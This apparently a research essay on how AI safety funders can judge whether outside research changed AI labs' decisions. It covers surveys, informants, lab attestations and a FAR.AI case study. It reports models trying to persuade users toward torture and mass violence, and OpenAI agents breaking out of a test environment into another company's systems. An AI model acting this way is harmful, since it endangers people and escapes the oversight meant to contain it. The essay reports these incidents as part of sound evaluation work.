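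The survey's list should also include sources other than outside research. INFORMS reports that 90% of managers named customers as a source of new projects, and 74% named their firm's own manufacturing operations. Walsh ranked university research fourth. Lab staff who see only a list of grantees may give them too much credit. A longer list would remind staff of the lab's own incidents, its customers and its competitors.

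But the Carnegie Mellon researchers needed only one manager from each lab because they had more than a thousand labs. A funder who surveyed one manager from each leading AI lab would get only a handful of answers, and none would be anonymous in practice. The funder would have to survey many people inside each lab instead.

### What AI researchers have answered so far

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI tools had improved their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, social media and its own staff's contacts. It knew enough about their employers to estimate their salaries, but it doesn't say how many worked at AI labs. The results therefore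 can't substitute for a survey of lab staff. METR recommends a similar exercise inside the major AI companies.

METR's survey shows that technical people will attempt hard counterfactual questions. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to match the value of their previous month's work. A funder could ask how many months later a team would have made a change without a particular piece of outside research.

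People may not be able to answer such questions accurately. METR asked about the value of people's work in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that weren't worth much. It was more surprised that two of the questions about value got different answers, because it had designed them to get about the same one.

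In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Staff could overestimate the effect of outside research in the same way, and if the survey is truly anonymous, nobody can check the most extreme answers against the respondents' work.

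Some labs already poll their staff about AI tools. METR mentions two Anthropic surveys with fewer than 20 people each, and a third that polled 130 people on Slack. Adding a question about outside research to such a poll would take a lab almost no effort, though employees would be answering their employer.

Two older surveys come closer to addressing safety research. One, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers how familiar they were with safety research.

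In that 2021 survey, 15% of respondents said they were very familiar with AI safety, the answer meant for people who had worked on it, and 3% had never heard of it. But familiarity shows only that someone has encountered an idea, and a self-rating is unlikely to reveal which papers changed their work.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) collected expert opinions on how companies building highly capable AI should behave. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind was among the respondents who agreed to be named, but 18 others did not give permission. Evidently, some people will share even their opinions only if they are not named.

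### Letting a die answer

Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially if their employer runs the survey. Randomized response, a method Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, gives them some protection even if the employer sees the name on every answer.

In one version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Has outside advice led your team to drop a plan in the past year?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else tells the truth. A person who says yes can therefore always claim to have rolled a one.

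Suppose 60 people take part and 24 of them, or 40%, say yes. The die should have forced about ten people to say yes and ten to say no. That leaves 14 yeses among the 40 people who told the truth, which is 35%. As a formula, where 0.167 is the one-sixth chance of a forced yes and 0.667 is the two-thirds chance of a truthful answer:

(0.40 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.35

The die makes this estimate less precise, because the number of forced answers varies by chance. Its standard error is:

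√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.667 = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points

If the same 60 people had honestly answered a direct question and 35% had said yes, the standard error would have been about 6 points:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 60) = 0.062

With the die, the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 54%. Asking directly would narrow the range to between 23% and 47%, and the die method would need about 142 people to be as precise. These figures apply if the 60 are a random sample of a larger staff. If they were the whole staff, honest direct answers would give the exact share, but the die would still add an error of about 7 points.

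The protection is incomplete. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes five times in six, and someone whose true answer is no will say yes one time in six. In the example, hearing a person say yes raises the chance that their true answer is yes from 35% to 73%. An employer couldn't prove anything from that, but might well become suspicious. Forcing more of the answers would protect people better but make the estimate even less precise.

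The method also relies on people following the die's instructions. Someone who rolls a one may refuse to say yes when it is untrue, or may fear how a yes will look. If four of the ten people told to say yes said no instead, the number of yeses would fall from 24 to 20, and the estimate from 35% to 25%. For a harmless question, such as whether someone has read a published paper, a funder would do better to ask directly.

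### Small teams and contracts

Anonymous answers can still identify people. If a form asks for someone's lab, team, job and years of service, a colleague could often work out who filled it in. The funder can ask for fewer details and refuse to publish results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, but the grantee may have advised a team of six, whose results the funder then couldn't publish. Using a die to randomize answers wouldn't make a survey of that team useful, because with six people and the same 40% saying yes, the standard error would be 30 points.

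An employee who reveals a secret in an anonymous survey still breaches their confidentiality agreement, though the breach is harder to trace. Having respondents roll a die to decide whether to answer truthfully doesn't solve this, because most still give a truthful answer. The combined results may also reveal a secret, for example that half of a team abandoned a particular training method. It is safer to ask whether outside research changed any of the team's safety procedures, without asking which.

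A lab that gave its staff permission to answer would probably want some control in return. In its 2026 exercise on the risks of AI agents inside four companies, METR let each company withdraw silently until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. If a survey offered the same terms, labs with embarrassing results might withdraw, and the published average would come from the rest. A funder should ask labs to agree beforehand that any withdrawal will be public.

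### Who answers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, although it paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200. METR's own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. A funder who sends a survey through friends at a lab would probably also get more replies, but from people who already think well of outside safety research.

A large number of replies doesn't fix the bias that arises when people who have used a grantee's work are more likely to reply. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 have used the work. If 30% of those 100 reply, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the funder receives 30 replies from users and 45 from everyone else. Based on these replies, 40% of the lab's technical staff would appear to use the grantee's work, when the true figure is 10%.

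A funder could use the Carnegie Mellon researchers' methods by confirming each address, sending reminders, and then asking some of the people who didn't reply one or two questions. If a much smaller share of them have used the grantee's work than of those who replied, the main result is too high. The questionnaire should also be short, since many of METR's participants complained of fatigue.

### From "useful to me" to "changed what the lab did"

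Even an honest and complete survey can measure the wrong thing. Suppose all 60 people on a lab's safety staff reply, and 40 have read a grantee's work, 24 found it useful, and nine say their team changed something because of it. The funder should care more about the nine, though the grantee would be tempted to report that 40% of the staff found its work useful. If those nine people all belong to two teams, they could be describing only two decisions.

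To count the decisions, the funder would need to know each person's team, which could identify them. An outside survey firm could keep the team names to itself and give the funder only the number of separate decisions, but staff would have to trust the firm.

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, not only individual staff, about the effects of AI tools at a company. Managers are also more likely to know whether a useful idea changed a lab's plans, while researchers may know better where the idea came from. But a lab has too few safety managers for a survey to keep them anonymous. A funder could instead interview the managers about what changed and survey the researchers anonymously about what they used.

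## Informant networks

Some lab staff won't talk to an interviewer they have just met or trust an anonymous questionnaire, but will tell a friend what happened to a grantee's memo. If the friend works for a funder and the conversations continue, the staff member becomes an informant, meaning someone who repeatedly shares inside knowledge with a funder, within legal and contractual limits.

A funder who talks to the same informants repeatedly can learn how far to trust each one. Suppose an informant says in May that researchers at several labs admire a grantee's new method, and by December two labs have published papers using it. The funder then has some reason to believe the informant's next report.

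### A craft like intelligence analysis

Funders of political campaigns have argued for years about how far to rely on contacts. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) made an influential case for relying on them. It was written by Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had directed policy and research at a large foundation.

Teles and Schmitt began with how little can be learned from a campaign's result. In the United States, campaigners for health care reform and campaigners for a cap on carbon emissions each spent more than a decade and a great deal of money. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the carbon cap bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also warned against copying the winners' tactics, because opponents learn to counter them.

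Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst. The analyst reads official reports knowing that they leave things out, and she talks to insiders but believes some more than others. She even learns from people she knows are lying. None of her sources is reliable, but with enough experience she can put together a picture from all of them. Insiders may take years to trust an evaluator, so Teles and Schmitt advise foundations to keep such people on staff and respect their judgement.

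A known exaggerator can help a funder of safety research in the same way. Suppose the head of a nonprofit claims credit for almost everything labs do. If he describes his successes at two labs but never mentions a third that he also advised, the third lab probably ignored him.

### Judging the organization

Teles and Schmitt also proposed that funders evaluate advocacy organizations instead of single acts of advocacy. They wanted funders to ask whether an organization finds talented people, notices when circumstances change and abandons tactics that have stopped working. They praised conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote instead of requesting reports full of numbers. They added that an organization may be succeeding even if it keeps losing young staff to more prominent ones, because it trains people for the whole movement.

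A funder who followed this advice would ask whether a nonprofit understands how labs work and whether lab staff keep coming back for advice, and would worry less about whether the nonprofit's memo in March changed a lab's test. Those questions are easier to answer without learning a lab's secrets. But a funder can be sure that a nonprofit is excellent and still not know whether any lab acted on its advice. An endorsement of Forethought, for example, didn't show donors what Forethought's advice on model specs had achieved.

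Teles and Schmitt suggest asking an organization's peers how much influence it has, but they warn that peers have biases. Rivals for the same money may judge the organization too harshly, leaders with close personal ties to it are likely to be too generous, and every advocate has a strong incentive to exaggerate their own importance. In a field as small as AI safety, one informant could easily be a friend of the grantee, compete with it for grants, and claim credit for the same success.

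Even so, they think that people who work on an issue usually develop a fairly accurate sense of which peers to take seriously. They stress that a funder can map who talks to whom, but that being well connected is different from having influence. Someone might know researchers at every lab and attend every workshop without anyone acting on what they say.

Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired the experience behind Teles and Schmitt's argument but noted that it had little data and few citations. Teles and Schmitt did not test whether experienced evaluators agree with each other or do better than a checklist. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offered a compromise. Its framework lists nine conditions for funders to check in a project, such as effective champions and good timing, and is meant to support expert judgement rather than replace it.

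### A shield against bad metrics

More than a decade later, Teles and Schmitt explained the purpose of their essay in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Firetail is a consultancy that has built much of its approach to evaluation on the essay. Teles called the essay "more of a shield than a sword", something people could use to resist donors who wanted proof that a campaign would work before it began. Such demands produced what he called vanity metrics, such as the number of report downloads.

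Teles compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the target of a campaign survives day after day because the chamber is nearly always empty. Advocates can keep a bullet ready, but when it fires is mostly luck. He concluded that people almost always read too much into political success. For example, a safety nonprofit will look brilliant if its memo happens to arrive the week after a lab has a serious incident, but an equally good memo a month earlier might have had no effect.

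He did not reject measurement altogether. He would want to see what an organization measures to improve its own work, but he worried that those figures become an audit once a donor looks at them. Schmitt complained that much evaluation is self-justification, and urged funders to investigate things they don't know and want to find out.

Relying on knowledge that nobody can write down can also hide a grantmaker's mistakes, because others cannot easily show that its judgement was wrong.

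### How AI safety funders use their contacts

AI safety funders already work much as Teles and Schmitt recommend. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund justified one grant partly by noting that "multiple people we trust recommended" it. It supported another partly because an academic it trusted thought well of the applicant. More recently, *What's wrong with grantmaking* quoted a list of questions for assessing applicants, including how strongly their past colleagues endorse them.

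Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gives similar advice in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He has been a recommender three times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn created to direct his donations. He tells donors to compare notes with people they trust, and thinks this applies especially to lab employees with money to give. He believes donors do best to give where they have local knowledge. A donor who knows that someone does good work, when others don't, can support a project that would otherwise get nothing. Using local knowledge also avoids information cascades, in which people copy one another's choices and nobody checks the first one. But Mowshowitz had too little time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, and says he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

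The most developed argument for closeness comes from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He wanted staff to know a field's leading people well and to back projects that trusted, well-informed people were excited about. He accepted that some grantmakers would be friends with their advisers and grantees, and that this made it harder to be objective, but he argued that a rule against taking advice from friends would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

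These contacts can reveal influence that leaves no public trace. But some of the successes that most impress grantmakers are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders, including donors, still can't check them and have to trust the grantmaker instead of the grantee.

### The argument over written criteria

Critics, including rejected applicants, say that these funders make decisions too informally. Many grantmakers rose through the same community as the researchers they fund, and critics suspect that friendly relations and shared tastes lead them to favour familiar work. Rejected applicants have received letters with no scores and little explanation. The critics want funders to publish their criteria, score each application on each criterion, and explain in writing whenever they overrule the total. Otherwise, they argue, even the grantmaker can't tell whether a decision was based on the funder's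 goals or on a liking for the applicant.

They also doubt that grantmakers can learn from experience, because grantmakers so rarely find out whether a grant worked. This is a serious objection to treating evaluation as a craft. The scientists Collins studied could switch on their laser to see whether they had learned to build one, but a grantmaker who wrongly believes that a grantee influenced a lab may keep believing it for an entire career.

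Funders have some written criteria. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its grants on AI governance, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said that it weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund has scored applications from −5 to +5 and compared the average with a threshold, which shows how much the fund's managers liked a proposal but not why.

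Karnofsky answered demands for more justification by saying that the best opportunities often depend on scattered information that is hard to summarize. He argued that if staff had to persuade outsiders of every grant, they would choose grants that were easy to explain. Other grantmakers have warned that applicants would chase points, for example by arranging useless meetings if meetings earned points.

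A points system for hidden influence could have the same weakness as counting papers, but neither of the funders' replies is a good reason to leave the grounds for a decision unwritten. Open Philanthropy's own staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other people prepared the public versions later. A grantmaker could privately write, "I think there's a 60% chance that this advice changed the lab's tests, because someone who attended the meeting told me so." A colleague could still challenge that judgment, and it would give applicants no points to chase.

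### How many opinions the funder has

Informants who share friends, employers and sources are likely to make the same mistakes, so a grantmaker who has heard the same story from eight of them may feel surer of it than the evidence warrants.

Suppose each informant rates, from 0 to 10, how much a grantee changed a lab's practice. Each rating is the truth plus an error. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which is a measure of how large the errors tend to be, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error. The error in the average of n ratings then has this variance:

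σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With m independent informants, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent informants that would be as useful as the n the funder has:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For eight informants whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Informants | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
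|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The equivalent number of independent informants cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many informants the funder adds. When ρ is 0.5, a thousand informants provide less information than two independent ones.

A ninth informant from the same circle would raise the total only from 1.78 to 1.80, while an equally well-informed outsider whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.78. To get the full benefit, the funder would have to give the outsider about 36% of the weight rather than an equal one-ninth share.

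Nobody seems to have measured ρ among people who work in AI safety, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that Anthropic employees who donate will support similar causes, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It presents this as a testable prediction and does not claim that they will all agree. The same factors would affect what those employees tell a funder about Anthropic. A funder could roughly estimate ρ by recording informants' predictions and later checking how often they were wrong together.

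Errors correlate most strongly when informants repeat the same rumour. Suppose eight people tell a funder that a grantee's memo changed a lab's test. The funder asks each of them how they know.

| How the informant knows | Number of informants | Where the story started |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the meeting about the memo | 1 | The meeting |
| Heard it from the person who attended | 3 | The meeting |
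| Heard it from the grantee | 3 | The grantee |
| Heard it from the funder's own programme officer | 1 | The funder |

The funder has one witness and the grantee's own claim. The last informant is repeating something the programme officer said while asking around, which intelligence analysts call circular reporting. If the witness had talked to the grantee first, even those two accounts might not be independent, and the funder would have to allow for that when deciding how much the second one adds.

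### What a funder may not ask

A confidentiality agreement binds the employee who signs it, but a funder who asks her for confidential information can get into legal trouble too. In the United States and England, someone who knows about a contract and deliberately persuades one party to break it may have to compensate the other. A funder takes that risk by pressing an engineer to reveal which training method her lab has dropped. Offering her a job or grant in return would make the funder's legal position much worse.

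Under US federal law, a funder can be liable for acquiring a trade secret, even if they tell nobody, if they know or have reason to know that it reached them through a breach of a duty of secrecy.

A grantmaker can usually ask what an informant thinks of a grantee's published work, or whether the grantee's staff understand the problems labs face. The grantmaker should say at the start that they don't want confidential information, and stop an informant who begins to reveal any. A lawyer should review the standard questions, since the rules differ by country and by US state.

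The informant also has more to lose than the funder. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a lab could quietly take a suspected informant off sensitive projects. Even a grant can expose the informant. If only five people know that a lab has adopted a nonprofit's method, and a foundation doubles the nonprofit's grant the following week, the lab may guess that one of the five talked.

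A lab researcher at dinner may think she is chatting with a friend, while the friend, a grantmaker, plans to put her remarks in a grant file. She can't judge the risk of talking without knowing what the funder will do with the information. She may also find it awkward to refuse if she hopes for a grant or a job from the funder. The grantmaker should tell her beforehand how the funder will use her remarks, and let her take any of them back.

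Inside information became a more pressing concern in November 2026. Google and Meta had been publicly traded for years, but Anthropic went public only on November 19. Its staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

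US law forbids people to trade on important nonpublic information obtained through a breach of duty, and it can apply to both the insider who gives a tip and the person who receives it. Courts generally ask whether the insider benefited from the tip, but they have counted giving information to a friend who trades on it as a benefit. News that an outside test had delayed a lab's next big model could well matter to investors. If an informant mentions the delay and the grantmaker then sells the lab's shares, both could be in serious legal trouble.

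A foundation that accepts shares from lab staff must decide when to sell them while its own grantmakers are asking people about the lab, so what the grantmakers hear could influence the sale. It can reduce this risk by selling all donated shares on a schedule fixed in advance and by not sharing what grantmakers hear with whoever manages its investments.

### Money, marriage and old colleagues

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the price of the first public shares, according to Pollard. Some of that money may go to the nonprofits that advise the company or check its work.

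The people involved already have close ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. He led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy. The policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

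Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other organization to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Coefficient Giving's projection of its future funding depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. It therefore expects more money if OpenAI goes public, while funding an organization that has investigated OpenAI.

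These ties would mostly bias a funder's evidence toward overstating how much labs learn from outsiders. A grantee that hopes for donations from a lab's staff has a reason not to say that the lab ignored its advice. Staff who have donated to a grantee would like to hear that it made a difference. A funder whose donors work at the lab may also prefer to believe that the lab listens. None of this shows that anyone has given a dishonest opinion, since they could all sincerely believe that labs learn more from outsiders than they do.

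Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI labs and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has refused donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. Transformer found no published policies from the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI on donations from lab employees.

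Funders also have to decide how to handle their own staff's conflicts of interest. An early draft of the Long-Term Future Fund's rules barred fund managers from voting on grants to a partner or close relative, but only required them to disclose when an applicant was a housemate or close friend. Some readers thought this was too lax. The fund replied that the person with the conflict was often the only one who knew enough to assess the grant, so excluding them could mean the grant wasn't made. SFF's process has offered a middle course, in which a recommender with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but can't fund it.

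### Making the network more reliable

The most useful safeguard is for the grantmaker to record, for every report, whether the informant saw the event or heard about it, whom they heard it from, when, and what ties they have to the grantee and the lab. Someone who later reviews the decision can then notice if several reports began with the same person. A court could order the grantmaker to hand over these notes, so they shouldn't contain the lab's secrets, and informants' names should be kept separately.

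The funder should also look for sceptics, such as engineers with no friends in AI safety, people who left the lab unhappily and members of a team that rejected the grantee's advice. They have biases too, but are less likely to share those of the grantee's friends. As in interviews, opinions that go against a person's loyalties, such as a rival's praise or a close friend's doubts, deserve extra weight.

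Occasionally adding new sources keeps a funder's views from depending on a few friends. A funder can also change who asks the questions. SFF hires members of the community as temporary grantmakers, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and newcomers may know people whom the previous group didn't. But trust can take years to build, and a funder who replaced every contact each year would hear only what people tell strangers. Keeping some long-standing informants and replacing the others gradually makes more sense.

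One person can gather information while another awards the grant. Mowshowitz says that Tallinn set up SFF largely so that others would make his donation decisions and he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was trying to raise money. Lab staff and grantees may speak more freely to someone who can't reward them. The decision-maker can work from notes without names, which protects informants and makes it harder to favour a friend's opinion.

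A grantmaker's notes on a conversation with an informant may, like the circuit diagrams for Collins's laser, omit a detail that matters, such as the informant's hesitation before saying yes. A decision-maker who was not part of the conversation should therefore question the grantmaker before relying on the notes.

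## Statements from labs about what influenced them

An attestation is a statement by a lab, or by someone authorized to speak for it, that outside work influenced the lab. Informants often speak without their employer's permission, but a lab can tell a funder openly what influenced it. The lab knows what it decided and can choose to reveal its secrets, so it could answer questions that its staff can't. But it also has reasons of its own for giving or withholding credit.

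### From thank-yous to signed statements

The easiest of these statements to find are credits in papers and model reports, and some are much more useful than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why the company considered that model safe enough to release. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a set of research tasks developed by METR, and ran most of them with METR's software almost unchanged. A funder of METR can learn from this that Google used METR's work when deciding whether to release the model, but not what Google would have used without it.

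Google also credits unnamed "third party evaluator(s)" for testing the model for chemical, nuclear, cyber and other risks. It says their findings "informed" its decision about whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. But it adds that the findings were consistent with its own tests in most areas, so it would probably have reached the same decision without them.

Credits in policies can be even vaguer. Google describes its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, as "informed by the broader conversation" about such policies. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version, it credited collaborations with "experts across industry, academia and government". Almost anyone in the field could claim to be one of them. Even a list of names doesn't help much if the lab doesn't say what each person did. In the post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King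 (2026) thanks 19 people for Google's research on manipulation. Twelve of them wrote the study the post announces, but King doesn't say what the other seven did.

A company can also answer an outside questionnaire. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sends AI companies the same questions, and the answers are public.

A lab can be more candid in a private letter to a funder, because it chooses who reads it. Because these letters are private, there are no public examples, and funders can't easily learn from one another how much labs are willing to write.

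A signed statement about a particular decision would help a funder most, but labs have little reason to publish one. Rohin Shah's remarks in December 2025 about Google DeepMind's plans to monitor its systems came close, but he was speaking for himself, not the company.

### What a lab gains from giving credit

Crediting outsiders can improve a lab's reputation for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of outside testers. Giving credit also encourages outsiders to keep helping for free. A nonprofit that finds flaws in a lab's models can show its donors that the lab thanked it, and will probably want to test the next model too.

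Some labs have also helped pay for outside research, which gives them a reason to call that research useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund together in 2023.

Lawyers may advise labs against giving credit, because thanking someone for finding a flaw means admitting that the flaw existed and that the lab knew about it by a certain date. People have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and a lawyer defending such a case wouldn't want the other side to find such an admission.

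Researchers at the lab may also want credit for having an idea first, since their careers depend partly on such credit. Naming a specialist adviser can show competitors what the lab is working on.

A lab will give credit most freely when doing so flatters the lab and reveals nothing, as when an outsider tests a model and finds it safe. It will be most reluctant to give credit when an outsider has found a serious flaw in a model the public is already using, which is the case funders would most like to hear about.

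### When a statement costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. In the earlier example, ten grantees claim to have influenced a lab in private, and four of them are right. Suppose all ten ask the lab for a letter of support.

| Letters the lab writes | Share of letters that are true |
|---|---|
| To all ten grantees, to be polite | 4 of 10, or 40% |
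| To the four with influence and three of the others | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| To the four with influence and one of the others | 4 of 5, or 80% |

If the lab gives every grantee a letter, the funder learns nothing from it, because the chance that the grantee had influence is still 40%. Letters are useful only if the lab is willing to refuse some requests. But refusing might offend a grantee who could be helpful later, while a false letter takes only a few minutes to write, so a friendly lab will tend to agree.

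A funder can discourage false praise by asking the lab to name only the two most useful pieces of outside research it received that year. Crediting someone who hadn't helped would then mean leaving out someone who had. A statement that embarrasses the lab is also easier to believe, because a manager has little reason to invent an admission like "We had missed this problem and would have released the model with it."

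The lab will also be more careful if someone might notice a false claim, such as a colleague who reads the statement or a reviewer with access to the lab's records.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute sent its latest survey to nine companies on April 20, 2026. The survey has about 35 questions, mostly multiple choice, on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices. Companies can skip questions. The institute publishes every answer in full and asks companies not to include anything confidential.

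Five companies replied. Their responses to the opening questions, on whistleblowing policies, show how much a reply can vary.

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Linked to a public policy |
| Meta | Said that its policy was not public, but linked to a code of conduct that summarizes it |
| Google DeepMind, Z.ai | Said that nothing had changed since last year, and skipped the section |
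| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not return the survey |

xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. The four companies that didn't reply received the four lowest overall scores. Replying counts towards a company's grade and gives the reviewers more evidence in its favour, so the low scores don't prove that these companies had more to hide.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are truthful. Seven independent experts grade the companies, but they work from the same evidence. Readers can check some answers themselves when a company links to a document. For example, when asked in the survey whom its policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI did not select former employees, and readers can compare that answer with the policy. The answer is also more believable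 because it is unflattering.

The institute uses the questions to assess how safe a company's practices are, but a funder wants to know where those practices came from. This year the institute added questions about each outside tester's financial and other ties to the company, so a funder could suggest another: "Which outside finding changed one of your decisions in the past year, and what did you change?" Because the answers are public, a rival tester or a former employee could dispute a false one. But companies would still leave out any influence they consider confidential.

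### FAR.AI and Google

*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a funder's unusually specific account of influence on a lab. In it, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, explains a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI. It writes that a FAR.AI test revealed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to endorse mass violence. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI told Google, the company developed its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's rate of compliance by more than 50 percentage points.

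*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FAR.AI's researchers, describes the test. They asked AI models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, 100 of which encouraged acts such as torture and mass murder. Another model then judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with the 100 harmful acts, but when the researchers asked it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

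The public record gives this order of events for Google:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind researchers publish a classification of the ways AI can manipulate people |
| May 6, 2025 | Google releases a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which FAR.AI finds very willing to persuade people of extreme statements |
| Not published | FAR.AI tells Google |
| June 17, 2025 | Google releases the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro |
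| August 4, 2025 | FAR.AI tests the finished version and finds far fewer attempts |
| September 22, 2025 | Google adds harmful manipulation to its safety policy |
| November 2025 | Google publishes the results of its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 10, 2026 | FAR.AI reports that Gemini 3 Pro agrees to almost every request |

FAR.AI measured the fall itself and published its code, so anyone can inspect its method. The paper reports falls of about 50 points in two of the five harmful categories (physical violence and the sexual assault of minors). It is much less clear that FAR.AI caused these falls.

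FAR.AI has claimed more credit in some accounts than in others. In the paper, Kowal and colleagues attributed the fall "in part" to the impact of their research. In a blog post, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), they reported that Google "quickly started work to solve this for future models". In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI went further and said that its testing of GPT-5 and its disclosure of the persuasion results had "led to OpenAI and Google implementing fixes". FAR.AI also used the newsletter to ask for up to $4 million a year in extra donations. None of these accounts quotes Google, and neither does Founders Pledge.

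FAR.AI contacted Google after seeing the results for the May preview, and Google released the finished model on June 17, six weeks after that preview. For FAR.AI's message to have changed the finished model, Google would have had to receive it, decide what to do and retrain the model within those six weeks, which is possible but tight. If the message arrived after June 17, it can't explain the improvement unless Google altered the model after releasing it.

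The fall may also have been partly due to chance. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by FAR.AI's researchers, found that Gemini's willingness to make such attempts had fluctuated greatly between releases, with no overall trend towards refusing. Someone who reports a problem when it is at its worst will often see it improve afterwards, even if nobody acts on the report.

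In those later results, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high setting, which makes the model think for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it on 35%. Founders Pledge published its account months after the Gemini 3 Pro results but didn't mention them. Google may well have fixed the older model because of FAR.AI and then lost the fix when it trained a new one. If so, the influence was real but brief, which the funder would want to know.

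FAR.AI also told OpenAI and Anthropic about its results, and their newer models almost never attempt persuasion on these topics. FAR.AI may have influenced all three companies, or the industry may already have been improving its safeguards. FAR.AI could investigate by testing new models from a company it didn't contact. If those models had improved just as much, its private disclosures would look less important, although the company could have read the published paper.

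### Google's own account

Founders Pledge's other claim, that Google built its own manipulation evaluations after hearing from FAR.AI, has weaker support. Google published such evaluations afterwards, but it traces them to a classification its own researchers published in 2024, a year before FAR.AI's test. Google DeepMind doesn't mention FAR.AI when describing the evaluations, although it names METR's benchmark in the same report. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google's method in more detail, and its review of related work discusses six other benchmarks but not FAR.AI's.

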